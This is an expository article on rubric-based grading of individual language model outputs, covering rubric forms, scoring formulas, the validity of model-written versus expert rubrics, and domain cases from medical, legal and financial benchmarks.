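# Rubric-based evaluation of individual language model outputs: validity and limits

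## Rubrics, graders and scores

Rubric-based evaluation judges a language model's outputs one at a time against written criteria. An output is whatever the model returns for an input, such as an answer to a medical question or a summary of a contract. A rubric is a set of criteria, often with points or levels, and each criterion is one requirement, such as "tells the user to see a doctor today". The grader, who applies the rubric, may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents open-source software for this kind of grading, calls judging by LLM the default way to evaluate generated text at scale. The grader judges the output on each criterion, and a formula turns those judgments into a score.

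### Why string matching fails

A question with one short answer does not need a rubric, because a program can compare the model's text with a key. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models this way on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as the age at which a vaccine becomes free. The models filled in a form, and a response counted as correct only if every field matched the key exactly. Epstein designed the questions to suit this method. Of the 228 fields, 188 took a number or a yes or no, 14 took a choice from a published list, and only 26 took free text.

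Matching becomes unreliable once models can phrase short answers freely. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared exact matching with human judgement on answers to factual questions. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 answers that annotators judged correct (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers paraphrased the reference answer, and in other cases the reference answer was incomplete or partly wrong. A looser test, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, cut the false rejections to 19 but accepted 2 of the wrong answers.

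No answer key can list every good answer to an open-ended request. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a request to name three cities in Europe, to which two correct replies may have no city in common. A wrong answer can also share most of its words with a correct one. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) points out that a student can repeat much of a reference answer while reversing cause and effect. Similarly, "give the baby ibuprofen" and "do not give the baby ibuprofen" differ by only two words but have opposite meanings. A person or program therefore has to assess the meaning of such answers, and needs criteria for doing so.

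### Where rubrics come from

Schools and universities faced this problem long before language models existed. *(Re)Articulating Writing Assessment* dates the charge that essay marks are unreliable to 1912. In 1941 the College Board, which sets entrance tests for American universities, dropped essays under pressure to test and admit students for the war.

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) measured how much readers disagreed when grading student writing. The 53 readers included English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives. Each graded papers from a set of 300 by first-year college students, using nine possible grades and no common standard. Of the papers, 94% received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between readers was 0.31, where 1 is a perfect linear relation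 and 0 is none. More than half of the variation in grades came from chance or from one reader's individual taste.

The rest of the disagreement followed a pattern, with the readers falling into five "schools of thought". *An assessment beach read* (Suskie, 2015) lists the five corresponding factors as ideas, form, flavour (such as style and sincerity), mechanics (such as grammar and punctuation) and wording. By 1974 Diederich had developed these into a rating slip with eight criteria, each scored on a five-point scale, with ideas and organisation counting double. The descriptions of high, middle and low work for each criterion came from two years of testing. The word "rubric" appeared in this sense in a 1977 volume on evaluating writing. In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), the education researcher James Popham traces the word to the red headings that monks gave the sections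 of a manuscript.

Diederich's readers lacked reliability, which is how far repeated gradings, or gradings by different graders, give the same result. Validity, by contrast, is how far evidence supports the interpretation and use of a score. Suskie reports that, of the five factors, only mechanics and wording correlated with scores on the writing tests of the day. A punctuation test can give the same mark whoever scores it and still be a poor basis for saying that a student writes well. Similarly, an LLM judge may consistently return the same wrong verdict.

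### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Rubrics come in three forms, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts from educational assessment. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall mark, even if the rubric lists several things to consider. With an analytic rubric, the grader gives a separate mark on each of several dimensions, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 out of 5 for clarity. With an atomic rubric, the grader answers a series of yes/no questions about whether the output has particular features. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians, uses atomic rubrics.

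Not everyone counts the holistic and atomic forms as rubrics. Chen and colleagues treat the holistic form more as a forerunner of rubrics than as a full rubric. Some education researchers would exclude the atomic form, which they call a checklist, because they hold that a true rubric describes what work looks like at each level of quality. Many rubrics in use mix types. The *Autorubric* software, for example, accepts yes/no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories in one rubric.

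The main argument for finer-grained scoring is that it helps locate faults. A developer cannot tell what to repair from a holistic mark of 4 out of 10, nor can a researcher tell which part of the judgement graders disagree about. Marking several qualities at once can also cause a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for the others. To avoid this, Rao and Callison-Burch have the judge model decide one criterion per call, so two judges and ten criteria take twenty calls. The drawback of finer-grained scoring is that no one judges the answer as a whole, and the overall score is calculated from the separate marks.

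### From verdicts to a score

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "My two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5. What should I do?" A doctor has written four criteria for grading the reply. Three describe things a good reply contains and are worth positive points. The fourth describes a fault (suggesting a drug unsuitable for a baby that young) and is worth negative points, so a reply that meets it loses points.

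Answer A tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor that day and to keep offering milk. It also suggests infant ibuprofen to bring the fever down in the meantime. Answer B gives a careful list of warning signs that require an ambulance, such as trouble breathing. If none are present, it advises the parent to wait and see.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor that day | +10 | +10 | 0 |
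| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Says to keep offering feeds | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total, out of a possible 18 | | 5 | 5 |

The formula in *Autorubric* adds up the points for the criteria that the output meets, penalties included, and divides by the sum of the positive points alone:

score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ (all positive points)

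For answer A, the score is (10 + 3 − 8) ÷ (10 + 5 + 3) = 5 ÷ 18, or 0.28. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault.

Answer B also scores 0.28. Answer A would get the sick baby to a doctor but contains a mistake about a drug, while Answer B would leave the baby at home. Few doctors would call them equally good, and a developer would have to fix different problems in the models that wrote them.

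Such ties are common. Four yes/no criteria allow 16 patterns of verdicts, but with these points they yield only 10 different scores, and five of the patterns score 0. An irrelevant reply scores 0, and so does one that only recommends ibuprofen, because the formula raises its total of −8 to 0. Anyone who wants to know what a model did has to keep the separate verdicts as well as the score.

The points are themselves medical judgements. If the doctor had set the penalty at −15, answer A would have dropped to zero and answer B would have kept its 0.28. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) argue in *ExecRubrics* that weighted sums cannot properly express alternatives, dependencies between criteria or conditions that override the rest, so they write the scoring rule as a short program instead. A program can express "if the answer recommends ibuprofen, the score is zero" in one line.

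Smaller settings also change the score. *Autorubric* lets a judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and one option excludes that criterion from the calculation. If the judge did this with the warning signs in answer A, the possible total would fall from 18 to 13 and the score would rise to 0.38.

### Scoring one output or comparing two

A grader can also avoid absolute scores by using pairwise comparison, which means picking the better of two outputs. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which both outputs respond to the same instruction. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), much of the research on the reliability of LLM judges has used this set-up. The same paper calls awarding points against defined criteria the classical instrument of educational measurement.

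Pairwise comparison suits ranking models and collecting preferences, but a grader who prefers one answer to another has not established that either is good enough to send to a parent. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) assigns uses that need an absolute judgement, such as educational feedback, to single-output scoring.

Head-to-head comparison seems to separate models of similar quality better than rubric scoring does. *Before the Action* (2026) found that rubric scores clustered near the top of the scale, while head-to-head verdicts spread the same models out. But comparison can be biased by the order of the answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first.

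### Three levels of claim

People draw claims of three kinds from rubric verdicts, and each kind needs more evidence than the one before.

The simplest result is a verdict on one output, such as "answer A recommends ibuprofen for a two-month-old." Anyone can check this verdict by reading the answer. The grader may be wrong by missing a recommendation that is there (a failure of sensitivity) or by reporting one that is not (a failure of specificity).

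The next kind of claim is a rate over many outputs, for example that a model recommends ibuprofen in 3% of its answers to parents of young babies. An average rubric score is also a claim of this kind. Such claims need an input population, meaning the full range of inputs the claim is about and how often each occurs. The 3% might refer to tidy questions that a doctor wrote for a test or to what frightened parents type, and the model may behave differently on the two. Epstein is unusually exact on this point. The best model in that study answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, and the margin of error is calculated by treating the questions as a sample of the precise, checkable rules that Epstein would write, not as a sample of clinical practice.

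The third kind of claim is about how outputs relate to each other, such as whether a model treats two people differently when the only thing that has changed is who is asking. Suppose a model, given the same facts about a fever, tells mothers to go to hospital at once and fathers to see a doctor some time that day. Both replies meet the +10 criterion, and a perfect grader who reads them one at a time will find no fault in either. Someone who already suspected the pattern could add a criterion about hospitals and count how often each group of parents gets that advice, but this requires comparing groups of outputs, which no single verdict does. Ordinary pairwise comparison would not settle the matter either, because graders only judge which of two replies is better.

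## How a rubric is written and what it leaves out

A grader reports only on what the criteria cover, so every claim based on the grader's verdicts has the same gaps as the rubric. Writers accept some gaps so that graders can apply the criteria consistently. Other gaps exist because nobody thought of the problem in time.

### Drafting and splitting criteria

The writer first decides which quality to measure. For the parent with the feverish baby, "a good answer" is too broad, because a reply can give safe advice and explain it badly, or the reverse. The writer then lists what a reply with the chosen quality would do. Some requirements appear in the request, and others follow from the situation. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user mentions neither.

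For each request in that study, two annotators separately wrote two to ten yes/no criteria without seeing the answers, so they could not tailor the criteria to an answer they liked. A senior reviewer merged the two lists, kept the criteria that had consensus and removed overlaps and contradictions. The team then spot-checked rubrics on further model answers. This procedure filters out personal taste, but it can also discard a real requirement that only one annotator noticed.

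Each criterion should contain one requirement. If a criterion reads "tells the parent to see a doctor today and explains why", a grader has no correct verdict for a reply that does only one of the two. Splitting the criterion solves this but adds work. In *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI can replicate research papers, a single rubric typically has hundreds of items, and expert graders needed tens of hours to apply one. The same paper suggests that a more reliable judge can work with coarser criteria.

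Splitting a vague criterion also changes what it measures. Suppose a doctor wants replies that "explain things clearly to a worried parent", and rewrites this as four checkable criteria:

- States what to do within the first two sentences.
- Gives a reason why fever is more serious in a baby this young.
- Explains any medical term it uses.
- Has no more than 150 words.

Graders would probably agree on these four criteria more often than on "clearly". But a reply could meet all four and still give the parent contradictory instructions: "Take her to a doctor today, because at this age fever can be the only sign of a serious infection. If she feeds well tonight, you can leave it until Monday." Another reply might calm the parent first and give the instruction in its third sentence. It would fail the first criterion, though many parents would find it clear. The doctor could keep the original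 wording as a fifth criterion, which would catch the contradiction but bring back the disagreement between graders. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their yes/no criteria favour "verifiability over nuance" and may suit creative writing poorly.

### Weights and overlap

Next the writer decides how much each criterion counts. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of 3 for a core need, 2 for a significant issue and 1 for polish. Penalties cover harmful content that a list of desirable features would miss, such as the ibuprofen advice.

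Overlapping criteria distort the weights. If one criterion asks for a doctor's visit that day and another asks the reply to treat the fever as urgent, most replies will meet both or neither, and the same piece of advice earns points twice. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare this to a doctor who counts two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence. They derive a limit on how often a weighted sum picks the worse of two answers:

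chance of error ≤ exp(−Ξ/2), where Ξ = (w·μ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw)

Here w holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better answer, and Σ describes how noisy the criteria are and how correlated their errors are. Suppose n criteria have the same weight, informativeness and noise, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then Ξ is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) times its value for one criterion. With ten criteria, Ξ is ten times that value if the errors are independent, but only about 1.8 times if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, Ξ stays below twice its value for one criterion however many criteria are added.

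### Piloting and revising

Testing a rubric on real outputs shows which criteria distinguish between them. Shen and colleagues automate this step. A model reads eight sample answers, drafts criteria, and splits any criterion that more than two of the answers meet. It drops near-duplicates and criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The process ends when too many new proposals fail these checks. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

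Keeping only the criteria that separate the sample answers works for choosing between those answers, but it can remove criteria that matter for other purposes. If all eight sample answers avoid a dangerous drug, a criterion about that drug doesn't distinguish between them, yet the next model might recommend it. A weak model's answer is also sometimes better than a stronger model's.

Reading outputs also changes what people look for in them, which Shankar and colleagues called "criteria drift" (cited in Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026, *Learning to Judge*). Revising a rubric is therefore normal, but a writer who revises it using the same answers it will later score may fit it to those answers' quirks. Using a separate set of pilot answers avoids this.

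### Design choices and their costs

A yes/no criterion is easier to apply than a scale, but it gives the same verdict to a slightly unclear reply and an incomprehensible one. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one judge model on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. Its verdicts matched the reference labels 87% of the time on a yes/no criterion for factual accuracy. On four criteria with ordered levels, they matched 38–58% of the time and were within one level 85–93% of the time. The criteria measured different qualities, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

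Generic criteria are easy to reuse and apply the same standard to every task, but good and bad answers often both meet them. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) compared rubrics at three levels of detail on medical questions: five general criteria, 37 criteria shared by groups of questions, and criteria that physicians wrote for each question. Judges preferred the good answer most reliably with the question-specific criteria, while the coarser ones produced many ties. However, the test favoured specific criteria because a model had written the bad answers to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions.

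Some criteria apply only if the answer meets another criterion. In RubricBench, one user asks for Java code to convert every possible SQL database query into the format of MongoDB, another database system. The human rubric requires the answer to state that covering every case is unrealistic, define a subset it supports, and implement that subset. The last criterion can't be applied if the answer defines no subset. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues warn that simply adding up the scores ignores these dependencies and can give credit for a step whose prerequisite is missing.

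With an unweighted sum, the writer doesn't have to defend particular weights, but a minor courtesy counts as much as a life-saving instruction. Weights fix that, but they don't make any criterion compulsory. Another RubricBench request was for a screenplay about a real American football quarterback. A judge model chose an answer with a fictional quarterback because it met four of the five criteria. An essential requirement needs an override, like the rule that gives zero to any answer recommending ibuprofen.

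### Rubrics written by models

Expert rubrics are expensive (HealthBench needed 262 physicians), so many developers have a language model write them. Chen and colleagues cite two results as evidence that this is dangerous, and the details of both original experiments matter.

The first is that human rubrics raised judgement accuracy by 27% on hard pairs of answers. It comes from RubricBench, where judge models picked the better answer in 1,147 pairs. Each judge worked with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric. These are four of the seven judges, with accuracy in per cent:

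| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The 27% is the gap between the last two columns in percentage points, and it ranged from 22 to 28 across the judges. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues selected pairs that were hard to judge, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs, or with models released since the study appeared in March 2026.

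In this test, though, the human criteria were clearly better than the models' own, and extra computing did not make up the difference. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per request, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 sampled rubrics than with four.

The model-written rubrics often missed the possibility that a request was impossible or incomplete. For the database request, one rubric required a particular software library and applied "all cases" literally. The judge accepted an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything and rejected one that accurately stated its limits. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The model-written rubric led the judge to prefer an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. The accuracy gap between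 model-written and human rubrics was widest on safety requests, where the human rubrics specified when to refuse. Accuracy was about 25–30% with the best judges' own rubrics and above 90% with most human rubrics.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared the generated criteria directly with the human ones. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. The researchers call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but that term is too harsh because the annotators kept their lists short and may have left out sensible criteria.

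Shen and colleagues evaluated rubrics on JudgeBench, another test of choosing the better answer, using 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with "naive" rubrics, whose criteria GPT-4o wrote from the question alone. When it also saw sample answers while writing the criteria, accuracy rose to 66.8%. Splitting and filtering the criteria raised it to 70.0%, and adjusting the weights for overlap raised it to 73.3%. Showing GPT-4o sample answers therefore improved accuracy far more than adjusting the weights did.

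The 42.9% is worse than guessing, and ties may be part of the reason. The judge prefers an answer only if its score is strictly higher, and general criteria often give both answers the same score. A rubric based on sample answers was not always better than no rubric. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57.4% with no rubric, 41.5% with a naive one and 56.0% with one based on samples. Splitting and filtering then raised the score to 61.1%, above the no-rubric result, and adjusting the weights for overlap raised it to 64.8%.

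Fu and colleagues attribute many omissions to having a single writer. They ask a model to write criteria in five roles, including user, domain expert and educator, and pool the results. For a request to analyze every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, a single-role rubric gave 3 points for listing them all, while the pooled rubric gave 3 points for acknowledging that this is impractical. With GPT-OSS-120B as writer and judge, JudgeBench accuracy was 67.8% using a single role that also saw a sample answer, and 74.8% using pooled criteria.

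The pooled NASDAQ rubric contains a second 3-point criterion for acknowledging that the request is too broad. Fu and colleagues remove only word-for-word duplicates, because they think a concern raised by several roles may deserve extra weight. Shen and colleagues would treat this repetition as double counting. Both views can be right. Agreement between independent experts is evidence that a concern is important, but five roles played by one model are hardly independent.

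Human-written rubrics do not always outperform automatically generated ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three sources of rubrics for long answers. Its automated method won 70% of its matches, against 40% for rubrics from a model's own knowledge and 28% for human-written ones. A higher win rate does not establish that a rubric produces more accurate verdicts. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), models trained with human rubrics usually outperformed those trained with synthetic ones, but matched or slightly trailed them on a few measures.

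Expert-written and generated rubrics also differ in length. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that experts averaged between 7.4 and 30.5 criteria per rubric, depending on which of four benchmarks they were writing for. One simple generation method averaged between 19.5 and 22.1 on the same benchmarks, which suggests that its rubric length had little to do with the task.

### Do models understand each other's criteria?

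In GER-Eval, published in February 2026, Siro and colleagues had five models write criteria for judging chatbot replies, dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries, and then apply them. The models typically wrote five to eight criteria per task. Depending on the model and prompt, between 59% and 94% of the distinct criteria matched one that humans had used.

Each model applied the criteria it had written fairly consistently, whether or not the prompt included scored examples. When several models used the same criteria, how closely they agreed depended on the task. When they scored dialogue with criteria that Llama had written, their agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On biomedical summaries it stayed below 0.2, whether Llama or GPT-4o had written the criteria.

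Chen and colleagues conclude that writing a rubric with one model and using it with all others is flawed. Their dialogue results do not support so general a warning. Their biomedical results do not show that model-written criteria were at fault, because the models also did poorly there with human-written criteria. The models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.30 or less on biomedical summaries, and at 0.77 or more on dialogue. The models may have lacked the knowledge to judge the biomedical text.

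### An ordering agent and three axes

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows what a missing criterion does in a working product. The paper studies an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. An LLM judge marked test conversations pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge could also add a free-text note about a suspected bug.

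Human reviewers read the full conversations, including the agent's calls to its software tools. They recorded a defect pattern only if it recurred, and found 30:

| Kind of defect | Patterns | Matching axis |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the cart, quantities and earlier proposals | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Partly intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Guardrails, such as order confirmation | 3 | None |
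| Recovery, such as after a cancelled request for staff | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

Fifteen of the 30 patterns had no axis that covered them. In one such scenario, the customer announces a dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway, so a safe agent has to check the allergy against what is already in the cart. In another, the customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee and then says to confirm, so the agent has to remember which order that means.

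The judge still often reported such problems. It wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations, and a keyword search classed 114 of those notes as describing cart or confirmation defects. The judge filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice", so a reader of the scores would have concluded that the agent had a problem with its tone.

The release gate, the automatic check that can block a release, had a separate fault. It passed all 220 conversations because it did not use the rubric scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 in which the agent responded but the judge noted a quality problem.

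The two faults need different repairs. New axes would put the defects under the right heading but would not make the gate catch them. Connecting the gate to the existing axes might have stopped many faulty conversations, though under the wrong label. The "one in five" in the title refers to the gate, which caught 2 of 9 defect patterns in one batch and none of 23 defects in another, so that figure does not measure how much the rubric missed.

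Zhang, Wang and Lei did not test the repairs. They expect new axes to correct the labels but to recover few of the missed defects that depend on several turns. To catch those, the judge would also need a record of the cart and earlier proposals. The study covers one agent, and its test conversations contained more of these multi-turn problems than ordinary traffic would. The human count of defects is probably too low. When two people independently checked 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

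### A theorem about fixed rubrics

More axes would have helped the ordering agent, but no list of criteria can cover every possible idea of quality. *CARMO* (2024), which proposes writing new criteria for each request, includes a proof of this for weighted sums. Take any finite set of criteria c₁, …, cₙ, each of which assigns a number to every pair of request and answer. Then there is some "true quality" R that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of those criteria. Even the best weights predict R no better than guessing its average every time:

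min E[(R − Σαᵢcᵢ − β)²] = Var(R)

The proof is geometric. The weighted sums of n criteria, plus a constant, form a space of at most n + 1 dimensions. With enough different answers, the space of possible quality functions has more dimensions than that, so it contains a function R at right angles to every weighted sum.

A rubric can fail to predict usefulness because its formula for combining criteria is poor, even when the criteria are adequate. Suppose one criterion is "tells the parent to call an ambulance" and the other is "tells the parent to drive to hospital". A reply is useful if and only if it gives exactly one of these instructions, and all four combinations are equally common. Half the replies that mention an ambulance are useful, and so are half of those that do not. The same is true of driving, so no weighted sum of the two criteria predicts usefulness, but the rule "exactly one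 of the two" predicts it perfectly. No formula helps, however, if quality varies only among answers that receive identical verdicts.

The theorem proves that for any fixed rubric, a quality function exists that defeats it, but not that the rubric fails on its own task. The proof constructs this function after the rubric is fixed, so the function may not correspond to anything people care about. On a real task, the writer starts with the quality to be measured and chooses criteria to fit it. *CARMO* itself says that its theorems do not refute the use of fixed criteria in complex real settings. Chen and colleagues go further and write that the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with true quality approaches zero as tasks become more diverse, but the theorem does not establish how likely a bad case is.

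The theorem also doesn't favour criteria written afresh for each request. The final score from any such method can be treated as a single criterion, and by the same proof there is a quality uncorrelated with it. The case for adaptive criteria therefore rests on experiments, and the gains in *CARMO*'s own experiments were uneven. With GPT-4o as judge, *CARMO*'s accuracy on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers was 93.3%, compared with 88.5% for a standard judging prompt. With GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, both methods scored 63.3%.

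## How rubric development differs across domains

Rubric writers follow similar steps in most fields, but they differ on who has authority over what is right, what evidence settles a criterion, how to treat acceptable alternatives, and which errors are most serious. For example, a doctor can cite a clinical guideline for a criterion that a reply should send a feverish two-month-old to a doctor that day, but a novelist who wants a surprising ending has no comparable source. Chen and colleagues' survey sorts criteria by whether they are based on the request itself, the behaviour of models, or outside knowledge such as statutes and financial guidelines. Criteria in medicine and law rely heavily on outside knowledge, which differs between countries and changes over time.

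### Medicine: doctors and guidelines

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, relies on the judgment of the 262 physicians who wrote its criteria. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Every criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following.

Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. For example, one criterion for a conversation about chest pain gives 9 points for telling the user to call the emergency number. The 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many conversations and cover recurring situations, such as emergencies and missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) explain in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that, for some conversations, physicians also agreed on a label for the kind of uncertainty involved. A good reply can ask for a detail the user has left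 out, but it should admit the uncertainty when medicine has no settled answer, since another question won't help.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, uses exactly 30 yes/no criteria for each case. In a pilot, short rubrics missed core content, long ones overemphasized minor details, and most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria. A fixed length also lets the researchers use one threshold for all cases. However, a case that needs fewer than 30 criteria gets extra ones, which count as much as the essential ones.

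The 141 physicians who built the cases could draw on a bank of 73 consensus criteria, but they tailored each rubric to its case, and about 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. Averaged over 11 models, replies met 60.2% of the shared criteria, which cover general matters such as communication and disclaimers, but 38.8% of the criteria on the clinical content of a case. In simple cases, a larger proportion of the criteria are shared, which may partly explain why models score higher on those cases.

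Zheng and colleagues also had physicians write replies to 285 cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them. The replies met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, so the rubrics describe a much fuller answer than these doctors wrote. The researchers therefore set the threshold at 10. If a reply meets s criteria, its credit is:

credit = max(0, s − 9) ÷ 21

A reply that meets 9 criteria scores 0, one that meets 10 scores about 0.05, and one that meets all 30 scores 1. Any 10 criteria are enough to pass the threshold, so a reply can pass and still recommend a dangerous dose. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

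Doctors wrote HealthBench's criteria, but according to *GAPS* (2025), which derives its own rubrics from clinical guidelines, the benchmark does not formally link those criteria to medical evidence or explain why some carry more weight than others. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark built on clinicians' real chats, against clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria on clinical matters, 881 (89%) had support in a guideline passage. The relevant guideline did not address 67, contradicted 28 and acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus on 9. A language model did the matching, with manual checks, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%. These results partly answer the criticism in *GAPS*, but the check did not cover the points attached to the criteria, so the objection about weights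 stands.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed the rubrics in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* so that every criterion that makes a medical claim points to a passage in a particular version of a source. A software agent marks each criterion as verified, insufficiently supported or mismatched, and physicians review its findings. A mismatch means the evidence does not apply to the case, as when a writer cites a guideline on fever in schoolchildren for a two-month-old.

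Rubric writers also have to decide whether a reply must cite its evidence. Zhao and colleagues built scenarios from laboratory reports, and some of their criteria required a reply to state the relevant rule and name a source. Ten models averaged 0.165 on these criteria, compared with 0.366 on criteria for applying evidence to the patient. The models apparently often used a rule without citing it, which is a more serious fault for a doctor who wants to check the advice than for a parent who needs to know what to do.

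The most serious errors in medicine are those that endanger the patient, and benchmarks penalize them differently. HealthBench subtracts points for them, but good content elsewhere in the reply can offset the loss. Zhao and colleagues give an item no points if the reply contains any of the safety-critical errors listed for that item.

### Medical criteria in another country

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan and compared the result with a plain machine translation. In one conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a reply by Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. The reply scored 0.51 under the translated criteria, which required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised it for not suggesting aspirin, and 0.84 under the adapted criteria. Of the 54 replies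 that eighteen models gave to this conversation, none met the translated criterion on emergency calls and 48 met the adapted one.

Adapting a rubric for Japan takes more than replacing foreign names with Japanese ones. In a case about cough syrup, changing only the name would have produced a criterion that penalised a true statement about the Japanese product, which has different ingredients. Reviewers also caught a draft criterion that named a Japanese institution for a service that does not exist in Japan. These errors are easy to miss because the criteria look local.

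Translation had little effect on the ranking of models. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.82, where 1 means the same order. But when the grader marked identical replies under both rubrics, its verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% of the unchanged criteria, where the changes were noise from grading twice. A developer could use the translated version to compare models, but a Japanese clinic could not rely on it to check whether a model gives correct emergency advice.

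Rubric writers can also decide in advance which sources take priority. The criteria bank in ClinConsensus puts Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian and other Asian ones, then those written mainly for other populations, and requires a justification when a reply uses a lower-priority source. The rubrics in *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) mostly cite British and American guidance, and the paper warns that they may not transfer to other health systems.

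The Japanese team also found faults in HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid advice. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for recommending that a medication be stopped, because several physicians had written criteria that nobody reconciled. A reply loses a net 3 points if it recommends stopping the drug and misses 7 available points if it doesn't. Even if competent doctors write the individual criteria, someone still has to read the whole rubric to catch such conflicts.

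### Law and finance: practitioners and jurisdictions

Legal advice depends on jurisdiction even more than medical advice depends on the health system. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 law and finance professionals for *PRBench* and encouraged them to indicate the jurisdiction in their questions. The 1,100 tasks cover 114 countries and dependencies and 47 US states and territories. The lawyers had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience.

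Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, with 19,356 across all tasks, and each criterion has a nonzero weight from −10 to 10. The expert first picks one of six levels of severity, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. A critically important criterion adds 8 to 10 points, and a minor irrelevance subtracts 1 to 3. Because each level has a fixed range, one expert's 9 can't mean the same as another's 4, though experts can still disagree about which level a criterion belongs in.

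A second expert reviewed and edited each draft. An independent expert then marked each criterion as valid or not, and agreement was 93.9%. That figure supports the listed criteria, but it doesn't show that the rubrics are complete or that two people would give the same verdict on a reply.

In finance, a calculation or a regulation can settle many criteria, but a correct figure isn't always enough. PRBench has a separate category for whether a reader can follow and audit the process. The process matters because two competent analysts can value the same company differently if one assumes 3% growth and the other 5%, so a rubric that accepts only one figure would penalise a sound analysis. A better rubric would require the reply to state its growth rate, justify it and calculate correctly from it.

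For *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts agreed on eight legal standards before writing any rubrics. The standards cover recurring needs, such as urgent procedural steps, missing facts, differences between jurisdictions and legal uncertainty. The experts then wrote 12,337 criteria for 649 Chinese legal questions. Some were general and based on the standards, and others were specific to the facts. Questions from people seeking legal advice have 22.4 criteria on average, and examination questions have 9.9. Experts wrote a reference answer to guide each rubric, but a reply does not have to match it.

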